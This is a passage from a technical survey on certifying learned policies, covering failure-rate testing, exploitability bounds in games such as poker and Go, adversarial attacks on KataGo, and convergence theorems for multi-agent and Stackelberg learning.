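Like any limit on expected cost, the guarantee permits a few very harmful responses among many harmless ones. The zero point of the learned scores is also uncertain, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to separate harmful from harmless responses around zero, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out. An assessor should therefore have people rate responses near the threshold before relying on that threshold.

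The final test in the published pseudocode also needs correcting. It compares the bound with 0 instead of $\tau$, which is too lenient whenever $\tau$ is negative.

### Testing many policies

If an engineer tests 20 policies that all just miss the target, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Reporting only that one hides how many were tested. Dividing $\alpha$ by 20 corrects for this, and raises the number of clean runs per policy from 2,995 to 5,989. *SNPL* (2025) presents a more refined version. It first narrows the list of policies, then uses bounds that hold for all the remaining policies at once, and returns the baseline policy if none passes.

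Repeated rounds of improvement cause the same problem. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most $2\delta$ over any number of rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds, which reaches 50% after ten rounds with $\delta = 0.05$. Reusing the test data between rounds weakens the guarantee further, because earlier results influence which policy comes next.

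Extending a test after it fails weakens its guarantee. Suppose an engineer plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740 because a test of that length allows one failure. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can then pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 runs or one failure in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%. The engineer should fix the stopping rule before testing begins.

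### Runs that are not independent

Suppose a delivery robot makes 30 trips a day for 100 days without a failure, and the weather determines whether all of a day's trips succeed or fail. The 3,000 trips then count as only 100 independent tests, which show a failure rate below 3%, whereas 3,000 independent trips would show one below 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor doubts that test runs are independent, more runs without a failure can eventually lower confidence. Suppose an assessor wants a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and considers three possibilities.

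| Possibility | Initial probability | After 50,000 clean runs | After 1 million clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, failure rate of 1 in 100,000 | 75% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Independent runs, failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 | 24% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Same rate just above 1 in 10,000, but all runs fail or none do | 1% | 2.1% | 99.7% |

Even a good system should fail about ten times in a million independent runs. A perfect record therefore suggests that the runs are not independent, perhaps because the test cases are too easy or the test equipment misses failures. If the system could be completely free of faults, that would better explain a perfect record, and confidence need not fall sharply. Otherwise, the assessor needs evidence about the test itself, such as a check that it detects deliberately inserted faults.

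### Rare failures

Three million runs may be impossible on a physical machine, and any retraining restarts the count. An engineer who knows how often a dangerous condition occurs can test the policy under that condition separately. If a sensor fault occurs in one run in 10,000, then 300 clean runs with the fault switched on show that the policy fails in at most 1% of such runs. Failures during this fault therefore occur in at most one run in a million overall. The engineer still has to bound failures without the fault, which may also take three million runs.

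More general methods make all kinds of disturbances more frequent and weight the results to compensate. Calculating the weights requires knowing the probabilities of the disturbances. An adversary that searches for failures can find them sooner, but the share of searches that succeed is not a failure rate.

### Conditions that differ from the test

Test runs support a claim about deployment only if both have the same mix of conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real operating conditions. Suppose a policy fails in 0.5% of runs in rain and never in dry weather. If 10% of the test runs are in rain, the measured failure rate is about 0.05%. In a city where half of all runs are in rain, the true rate is 0.25%.

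If no situation is more than $c$ times as frequent in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the tested rate. In the example, $c = 5$ and the failure rate in use equals this bound. No such $c$ exists for situations that the test omitted, or for those that an attacker can cause at will.

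## Bounding how much an opponent can gain

An opponent can study a frozen policy, find the situation it handles worst and create that situation in every game. Test runs against other opponents don't bound how much the policy can lose this way, so a guarantee has to cover the worst possible opponent.

### Exploitability and the Nash gap

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy $x$ is the amount by which its expected reward against a best response falls below the game's value $v$:

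$$\text{expl}(x) = v - \min_{y} u(x, y),$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the expected reward of $x$ against the opposing strategy $y$. Suppose a program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the loser of each round pays the winner 1. The value of this game is 0.

| Opponent always plays | Program wins | Program loses | Program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
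| Paper | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

An opponent who mixes these actions gets an average of the three results, so always playing paper is a best response and the exploitability is 0.1. A tester who tried only opponents that always play rock, always play scissors or choose uniformly at random would find no loss.

The Nash gap depends on all the players' strategies together. If the program plays against someone who always plays rock, the opponent could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, but the program could gain 1 by switching to paper itself. The Nash gap of this pair is therefore 1, although the program's exploitability is 0.1. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the Nash gap is $\varepsilon$, each strategy's exploitability is at most $2\varepsilon$.

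### Exact best responses and trained attackers

A poker player can't distinguish between states that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. A group of such states is called an information set, and a strategy gives a probability for each action in each information set.

A computer finds an exact best response to a fixed strategy by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the responder's information sets, it weights the possible states by the probability that the cards and the fixed strategy lead to them, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. One pass over the game tree gives the exploitability exactly, apart from rounding errors.

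Many games are too large for this calculation, so researchers train an attacker against the frozen policy instead. ISMCTS-BR, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), uses deep reinforcement learning and tree search to learn a best response to a given agent. But such attackers give only a lower bound on exploitability, as *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out.

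For example, an attacker in the game above might learn to play paper 80% of the time and rock 20%. It gains 0.08 per round, which proves that the exploitability is at least 0.08. This result would not refute a supplier's false claim that no opponent can gain more than 0.09. A stronger attacker could refute it, but certifying any such claim requires an upper bound on the exploitability.

A weak attack may also reflect poor training of the attacker. In one experiment, Tseng and colleagues trained nine attackers in turn, each against a newer version of a Go program. Three did relatively poorly against their targets, but the last attacker beat those versions.

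Published evaluations often change measures as games get larger. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitability for small games such as Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck. For Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em, it reports average payoffs against other programs, which provide no upper bound on how much an opponent can gain. The idealised algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium, but the paper lists no guarantee for the practical version that uses neural networks.

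### From low regret to an upper bound

In two-player zero-sum games, a record of past play can give an upper bound on how much an opponent can gain. Suppose the players meet for many rounds. Let $\bar u$ be the first player's average reward, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average strategies. Each player's average regret, $R_1$ or $R_2$, is the extra reward per round that the player's best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play.

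Rewards are linear in each player's strategy, so playing against $\bar y$ earns the same as the average over all the rounds. It follows that

$$\max_x u(x, \bar y) = \bar u + R_1, \qquad \min_y u(\bar x, y) = \bar u - R_2.$$

The value of the game lies between these two numbers. Subtracting them gives

$$\text{expl}(\bar x) + \text{expl}(\bar y) = R_1 + R_2.$$

Neither average strategy can therefore have an exploitability above $R_1 + R_2$, however the players learned.

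In the security game from the background section, for example, the robot and the intruder enter a four-round cycle if they take turns switching to best responses.

| Round | Robot guards | Intruder enters | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | 1 |
| 2 | North | South | 0 |
| 3 | South | South | 0.5 |
| 4 | South | North | 0 |

The robot averages 0.375. Always guarding north would have earned 0.5, so its regret is 0.125. The intruder could have reduced the catch rate to 0.25 by always entering south, so its regret is also 0.125. The bound on either player's exploitability is the sum of the two regrets, 0.25.

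Both average strategies choose each gate half the time. Relative to the game's value of 1/3, the robot's exploitability is 0.083 and the intruder's is 0.167, which add up to 0.25. More cycles of this kind don't improve the bound, because the average regrets stay the same. A useful learning algorithm has to make them approach zero.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

An algorithm can't track the regret for every complete strategy in a game like poker. Even Leduc poker, with 288 information sets, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*). Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead keeps one running total for each action in each information set. It starts with uniformly random strategies and repeats these steps.

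1. For each information set, compute the expected reward of every action, assuming that both players follow their current strategies afterwards.
2. Weight these rewards by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the information set. Leave out the player's own probability of getting there, so that the algorithm can still evaluate situations that the current strategy avoids.
3. Subtract the weighted reward of the current mixture of actions from that of each action. The difference is the action's counterfactual regret.
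4. Add this regret to the action's running total.
5. In the next iteration, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, choose uniformly at random.

Suppose chance and the opponent's actions lead to an information set with probability 0.2. Folding there loses 1, calling earns 2 on average, and the player currently does each half the time, so it averages 0.5. The regret for calling is $0.2 \times (2 - 0.5) = 0.3$, and the regret for folding is $0.2 \times (-1 - 0.5) = -0.3$. If these are the first regrets recorded, the player will always call in the next iteration. If the totals later become 0.3 for calling and 0.1 for folding, it will call 75% of the time.

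The player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the largest total in each of its information sets, with negative values counted as zero. CFR keeps all these totals small, so the average regret after $T$ iterations is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Running four times as many iterations halves this bound. The guarantee applies to the average strategy over all iterations, which can differ greatly from the strategy in the last iteration.

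### Heads-up limit poker

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. After removing symmetries, the game has about $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets. They used CFR+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can be played again as soon as it proves useful. A cluster of 200 machines ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days.

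An exact best-response calculation showed that the resulting program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the game's unit of stakes, per game (mbb/g). Bowling and colleagues set their threshold at 1 mbb/g by imagining a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck makes results vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, so even after those 61 million hands, the opponent's average result would have a standard error of about 0.64 mbb/g, too large to distinguish the program reliably from an exact solution.

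The certificate for Cepheus comes from the best-response calculation, because the program plays its final strategy and the regret theorem covers only the average one. Bowling and colleagues discarded the average strategy after finding that it was more exploitable.

They also compared earlier programs' exploitability with their losses in long matches against Cepheus. All figures are in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
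|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Playing against Cepheus, a near-perfect poker program, does not reveal another program's worst weaknesses, because Cepheus plays to protect itself and does not look for a particular opponent's mistakes. Polaris narrowly won a match against human professionals in 2008, yet a best response would have won about ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Between 2008 and 2009, Hyperborean's losses to Cepheus fell slightly, while its exploitability, the amount a best response would win from it, rose by 65%.

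### Games that are not zero-sum

The regret argument requires that one player's gain be the other's loss. In other games, low regret guarantees only that the record of joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different strategy. The players' separate average strategies can still be far from a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two cars meet at a crossing every day. A car that goes alone earns 1, a car that waits earns 0, and both lose 10 if both go. The cars take turns, so each earns 0.5 on average. Always waiting would have earned 0 and always going would have earned −4.5, so each car's average regret is negative, at −0.5.

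Each car's average strategy is to go half the time. If the cars follow these strategies independently, they crash on a quarter of days, and each car's average reward is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-10) = -2.25.$$

A car could raise this to 0 by always waiting, so the Nash gap is 2.25. Averaging removed the coordination that made the original record safe.

### A certificate from the solver's own records

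Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, prove an exact formula for this gap in two-player games:

$$\text{Nash gap} = \max_i\,(R_i + \Delta_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is player $i$'s average regret, and $\Delta_i$ is their average reward during learning minus their reward from the average strategies. For each car, $\Delta_i = 0.5 - (-2.25) = 2.75$. Adding the average regret of $-0.5$ gives the correct gap of 2.25. In a zero-sum game, the two players' values of $\Delta_i$ are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the gaps are added.

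Finding $R_i$ exactly requires maximising over whole strategies. The certificate instead uses the CFR bound, which the solver can compute from its running totals. In the crossing game, this bound is 0, while the exact value is −0.5. The certificate is therefore 2.75, a valid but loose upper bound on the true gap.

Many of the best solvers update the players in turn, so the second player's regrets are measured against the first player's already updated strategy. The certificate adds a term for this mismatch. One version estimates the term from stored records alone, and a tighter version computes it with an extra backward pass over the game tree.

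Games with three or more players need a further correction. Suppose two guards always choose the same gate as each other, north half the time and south the other half. If they followed their average strategies independently, they would stand at different gates half the time, so an intruder's regret against the original pair does not measure what the intruder could gain against the averages. The extra term in the certificate also covers this case.

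Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc poker, modified so that after a tie each player recovers less than half of the amount wagered. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum. They ran 16 solvers on each game and kept the strategies with the smallest certificate. They counted a game as solved if the true Nash gap was at most 0.00001.

| Set of 64 games | Solved | Certified by the tighter version | Certified from records alone |
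|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the solvers | 57 (89%) | 57 | 57 |
| Held out | 59 (92%) | 59 | 58 |
| Third set | 57 (89%) | 57 | 57 |

Choosing strategies by their exact Nash gap solved the same number of games. In the first set, excluding 28 games with gaps of practically zero, the median certificate was 1.4 times the true gap. An earlier type of bound was typically about 1,300 times the true gap. In the first set's seven unsolved games, the certificate was at most 1.22 times the true gap, so the failures came from the solvers. However, no fixed ratio holds for every game.

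The certificate saved no computing time in these tests. Its records added about 25 seconds to a 92-second run, while computing the exact gap at all 128 checkpoints took about 0.02 seconds. Both methods must cover the whole game tree, so the certificate does not extend guarantees to games too large for an exact best response. Its main practical use is to show how much of the bound comes from regret and how much from lost coordination.

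The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the software rounded its calculations. The rounding errors were around $10^{-16}$, and the tighter certificate was at least 0.000004 below the threshold for every solved game, so rounding is unlikely to have changed the number of games it certified. A strict certificate would still have to bound the rounding error.

### Certificates for very large games

A checker can sometimes verify an equilibrium without visiting the whole game. Li and Huang cite 2020 work by Zhang and Sandholm that uses the structure of the game tree to shorten the certificate, which is the evidence that a solution is an equilibrium.

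Suppose a player's strategy earns 0.6, and one alternative opening move leads to a billion positions that nobody has examined. If the rules cap the player's reward after that move at 0.5, the checker can tell from the cap alone that the player cannot gain by switching. If the cap were 0.65, the player could gain at most 0.05 by switching, which may be small enough to accept.

This approach requires reliable limits on the rewards in the unexplored parts. If many branches could each contain a large gain, the checker has to examine them all, and the certificate is no longer small.

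### Exploiting an opponent within a risk budget

An equilibrium strategy may win little against a weak opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, choosing each action with probability 1/3 earns nothing on average against someone who always plays rock. Playing paper with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each earns an average of 0.1 against that opponent, but loses an average of 0.1 to someone who always plays scissors.

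In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) let an agent take such risks up to a fixed budget. The agent counts the opponent's actions and looks for frequencies that clearly differ from equilibrium play. It then models the opponent cautiously, assuming the smallest deviation consistent with the data.

Next, the agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and plays freely otherwise. A larger $p$ gives a more aggressive strategy. Before using the strategy, the agent computes an exact best response to it in the original game and rejects the strategy if its exploitability exceeds the budget.

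The agent's expected loss per hand, relative to the game's value, therefore never exceeds the budget, even against an opponent who knows its strategy. The guarantee holds even if the agent's model of the opponent is wrong, though a wrong model can reduce its winnings. An opponent who plays badly on purpose to provoke a risky response also gains no more than the budget.

In tests against 24 scripted Leduc opponents, the agent eventually gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent fully. Another method used the same data but mixed equilibrium play with a full best response to the model. Its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget.

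The guarantee limits expected loss per hand, so the total permitted loss grows with the number of hands. If the budget is 0.15 chips per hand, an opponent could expect to win up to 120 chips more than the game's value over 800 hands. The method also requires computing an exact best response to every candidate strategy, which restricts it to games small enough to solve.

### Go programs and trained attackers

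Go is far too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, so the evidence about Go programs consists of lower bounds on how much an opponent can gain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program playing at superhuman strength. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders. The attacker also won some games against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the same strategy.

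In the main version, called the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the attacker can capture it. Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query the copy's network to predict its moves but could not access its weights.

If players alternate colours, perfect play wins at least half the games on average. An attacker's 97% win rate therefore means that its victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. A win rate below 50% does not prove any exploitability in this sense, but if the attacker is a weak player, its wins still show that the victim makes serious blunders.

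Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how new attackers performed against each defence. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move, and a few hundred are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

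| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
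| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

More search helps KataGo resist attacks, but not reliably. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of training won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But the May 2024 network lost most of its games to another attacker even at 65,536 visits.

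Defending against a known attack took relatively few resources. After each round of training, the program usually beat all the earlier attackers, but an attacker could defeat it again by slightly changing the shape of the ring. Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves the way it does. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks or using methods designed to find equilibria.

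A later design, *ResTNet* (2024), combines transformer layers with the type of network that KataGo uses. It significantly reduced a cyclic attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Lowering one attacker's success rate does not put an upper bound on what others could achieve.

Ordinary matches are a poor measure of this weakness. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). He had a two-stone handicap, a large head start that *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) put at about 17 points. Wang and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, beat an earlier version of KataGo without playing good Go.

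In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can still beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing strange, bad moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is a player's account rather than the result of a controlled test. The article names AlphaGo as one program this method can beat, but gives no version or search settings.

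## Establishing that training converges to an equilibrium

Go programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, and the attacks on them show that this training can produce a strong player without reaching an equilibrium strategy. For some games and algorithms, a theorem guarantees that repeated updates lead to an equilibrium. These theorems are hard to prove because each player's best strategy changes whenever another player learns.

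### Why learners cycle

Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to maximise $f = xy$, while another chooses $y$ to minimise it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players follow their own gradients at the same time with steps of size 0.1, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

From (1, 1) the players move to (1.1, 0.9), and their squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 2 to 2.02. Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so the players spiral outwards, and their distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ in 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, and with steps of 0.01 the distance still grows by about 5% in 1,000 steps.

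A single learner that follows the gradient of a fixed objective in small enough steps keeps improving that objective, so it can't cycle. Two players with opposed objectives have no common quantity that improves at every step, so their training may cycle instead of converging.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains how the extragradient method stops the spiral. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. From (1, 1), the trial point is (1.1, 0.9), where the gradient gives an increase of 0.09 in $x$ and a decrease of 0.11 in $y$. Applying these changes to (1, 1) gives (1.09, 0.89), which is slightly closer to the equilibrium. After 100 steps, the distance to the equilibrium is 61% of its original value.

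Reward curves don't reveal cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays against a copy of itself always averages zero reward, so the curve stays flat even if the policy keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán simulated two players who started near the equilibrium and used multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret algorithm. After 2,000 steps, one player's probability of choosing rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.138, although the equilibrium probability is 1/3.

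### What converges, from where and how fast

Many classical theorems show convergence to an equilibrium only for the average of all the strategies played during training. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the equilibrium is to show heads half the time. In fictitious play, an old learning rule, each player responds to how often the opponent has shown each side. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation, both players had shown heads 50.25% of the time after 20,000 steps. Yet at each step they chose one side with certainty, so an opponent who knew the current policy would have won every round. A developer who saved only the final policy would have kept the most exploitable kind of strategy in the game.

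Average strategies are awkward to use with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their strategies. Yu and colleagues note in their work on NashPG that developers often have to either train another network to imitate the average or store the earlier agents. Drawing one of the stored agents at random before each game reproduces the average strategy.

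A last-iterate theorem guarantees that the current policy converges, so there is no need to average policies over training. Extragradient converges in this sense in the game $f = xy$. A local theorem guarantees convergence only when training starts close enough to the equilibrium, and often there is no way to tell how close that is.

A convergence theorem that gives a rate also bounds the error after a given number of steps, unlike one that holds only in the limit. In the example, extragradient multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.995 per step, so it takes about 1,460 steps to get from (1, 1) to within 0.001 of the equilibrium.

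### Leaders and followers

One way to reduce cycling is to let one player anticipate the other's response. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses $x_1$ to minimise a cost $f_1$, knowing that a follower will then choose $x_2$ to minimise $f_2$. The follower's best response $x_2^*(x_1)$ depends on the leader's choice, so the leader follows the total derivative of its cost:

$$\nabla f_1 = \nabla_1 f_1 - \big(\nabla_{21} f_2\big)^\top \big(\nabla_2^2 f_2\big)^{-1} \nabla_2 f_1 .$$

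The first term is the leader's ordinary gradient. The second is the effect on the leader's cost of the follower's reaction.

Suppose the leader minimizes $f_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2^2$ and the follower minimizes $f_2 = (x_2 - x_1)^2$, so the follower copies the leader. A leader that uses its ordinary gradient settles at $x_1 = 1$. The follower then also chooses 1, which gives $f_1 = 1$. If the leader uses the total derivative, $2(x_1 - 1) + 2x_2$, they settle at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, which halves $f_1$.

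The formula fails for $f = xy$ because the follower's second derivative is zero, which has no inverse. Zheng addresses such problems by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the second derivative. With $\lambda = 1$ and $x$ as the leader, the leader's update becomes $x + 0.1(y - x)$. The added $-0.1x$ term pulls $x$ towards zero, which turns the outward spiral into an inward one. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction shrinks and the update approaches the ordinary gradient update.

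### Stackelberg actor-critic

An actor-critic algorithm trains two components together. The actor is the policy, with parameters $\theta$, and the critic is a network with parameters $w$ that estimates the value $Q_w(s,a)$ of each action. Their objectives are

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_w(s,a)\big], \qquad \min_w\; L(\theta, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_w(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a))^2\big],$$

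where $Q^\pi$ is the true value under the current policy. The actor relies on the critic's estimates, and the critic's target changes with the actor, so the two components form a game even when only one agent is learning.

Zheng illustrates this with a one-step problem in which the actor chooses a number $\theta$ and earns $-\theta^2/5$. The critic can represent only estimates of the form $w\theta$, so its best response is $w = -\theta/5$. At $\theta = 0.5$, the ordinary actor update treats $w$ as fixed and uses a gradient of $w = -0.1$. The Stackelberg update uses the total derivative, which includes the change in the critic's best response and gives $-0.2$, the true slope of the reward. In simulation, the ordinary updates circled repeatedly before they reached the optimum at zero, while the Stackelberg updates took a more direct path.

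The convergence theorem, with the actor as leader, has four main conditions.

- Training starts close enough to a local Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point, both players' derivatives are zero, the curvature shows that each player is at a strict local optimum, and small disturbances die out.
- The derivatives change smoothly enough, and the actor's total derivative is bounded.
- The gradient estimates are unbiased, and their noise has limited average size.
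- The step sizes shrink at suitable rates, and the actor's shrink faster than the critic's. For example, the actor's could be $1/k$ at update $k$ and the critic's $1/k^{0.6}$.

The conclusion is that the parameters converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 as the number of updates goes to infinity. This seems too strong for a local result, because a large random error early in training could push the parameters out of the region where the theorem applies. An assessor should therefore read the conclusion as conditional on the parameters staying in that region.

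The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not cover the trained networks. The total derivative contains a product of several expectations, and Zheng estimates it with a heuristic that can be biased. Zheng also set $\lambda = 500$ in continuous control tasks. With that value, the players in the game $f = xy$ would still spiral outwards, though the effect of $\lambda$ on a network depends on the size of the network's second derivatives.

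Zheng compared three standard actor-critic algorithms with their Stackelberg versions on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. The Stackelberg version of DDPG, which uses a deterministic policy, clearly earned more reward on all four tasks when the actor was the leader. The advantage was less apparent for soft actor-critic, which rewards the actor for keeping its actions random. Zheng suggests that this extra reward already reduces cycling. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (2021) claims that the new versions "always outperform" the originals when the actor leads, but in discussing the results, Zheng says only that they did better or about as well. The Stackelberg versions also took roughly twice as long to train.

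### Two carts joined by a spring

Stackelberg MADDPG applies the same idea to two competing agents. The original MADDPG trains a separate policy for each agent with a shared critic and updates each policy with its ordinary gradient. The Stackelberg version updates one agent's policy with the total derivative instead.

Zheng tested both algorithms on two carts joined by a spring, each balancing a pole. The agent whose pole stays up longer earns 1 for every extra step, and the other loses the same amount. A game lasts at most 2,000 steps. The table shows the first agent's average reward over 100 games for each of four training runs. In the Stackelberg version, this agent was the leader.

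| Training run | MADDPG | Stackelberg MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −399 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 0 | −35.9 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 65.7 | 47.1 |

The leader won all 100 games in runs 1 and 4, drew in run 3 and lost by an average of 36 steps in run 2. Zheng concludes that the leader gains an advantage, but most of the evidence comes from run 1. In the other three runs, the first agent averaged about 36 with MADDPG and 4 with the Stackelberg version.

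Theory also gives little reason to expect a leader's advantage here. In a zero-sum game with a Nash equilibrium, a leader who plays optimally against a best-responding follower earns the value of the game. Any advantage must therefore come from how the agents learned or from the local solution they reached. Each agent also played only the opponent it had trained with, so the results do not measure exploitability.

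### What a local Stackelberg equilibrium leaves open

At a local Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader can't improve by changing its parameters slightly. A very different policy might still earn far more, and an opponent with a very different strategy might exploit the leader. In actor-critic training, the actor maximizes the critic's estimate of the return, so the true return can be low if even the best critic in the chosen class is inaccurate.

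The definition also contains no safety constraint. In the Stackelberg cart experiment, a player wins if the other player's pole falls first, so the leader in run 4 won every game even though its own pole fell after 164 steps on average.

### What is provable in Markov games

The table gives the main results for learning in Markov games. A stationary policy follows the same rule at every visit to a state, while a nonstationary policy can also depend on the step number.

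| Game and target | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, Nash equilibrium | Efficient learning algorithms exist |
| Potential game, Nash equilibrium | Agents that learn independently by policy gradient converge |
| General rewards, nonstationary coarse correlated equilibrium | Efficient decentralised learning is possible with shared randomness |
| General rewards, stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | Computationally hard, even with two players |
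| General rewards, Nash equilibrium | Computationally hard, even with one state |

Zero-sum games are easier because every state has a single value. An algorithm can solve a small zero-sum game at each state, pass the values back to earlier states and repeat. With a discount factor of 0.9, each pass cuts the largest error by at least 10%. With general rewards, a state can have several equilibria with different values, so there is no single value to pass back. Garrido-Merchán cites a stronger obstacle. Two games can have identical action values at equilibrium but different equilibrium policies, so no method that derives a stationary policy from these values alone can solve both.

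A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ that changes by the same amount as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. If players improve their own rewards one at a time, each improvement raises $\Phi$, so play cannot cycle.

Agents may still reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose two robots earn 4 each if they lift a heavy crate together and 3 each if they both carry light boxes. A robot that tries the crate alone earns 1, while the other earns 3 from its boxes. Lifting the crate together is an equilibrium with $\Phi = -1$, and both carrying boxes is an equilibrium with $\Phi = 0$. Garrido-Merchán calculates that robots that occasionally choose at random spend 85% of the time both carrying boxes and 12% lifting the crate together. With much less randomness, they both carry boxes 99.995% of the time.

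For general rewards, learners can aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, such as cars taking turns at a crossing. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gave an efficient algorithm, SPoCMAR, for learning a nonstationary one. Earlier methods either produced policies that depended on the whole history or needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions but almost ten million joint ones. The agents can run SPoCMAR without a central controller, but they need a shared source of random numbers to coordinate.

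### Why some equilibria are hard to find

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient general algorithm is known. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-hard. Their proof uses games in which two players take turns. Only one player's action matters in each state, so the players have nothing to correlate, and finding a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium.

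The problem remains hard in games where correlation does matter. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions. In these games, low-regret learning can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium if the players draw a shared random number at the start and use it to select a pair of stationary policies for the whole run. The hardness comes from requiring a rule that depends only on the current state.

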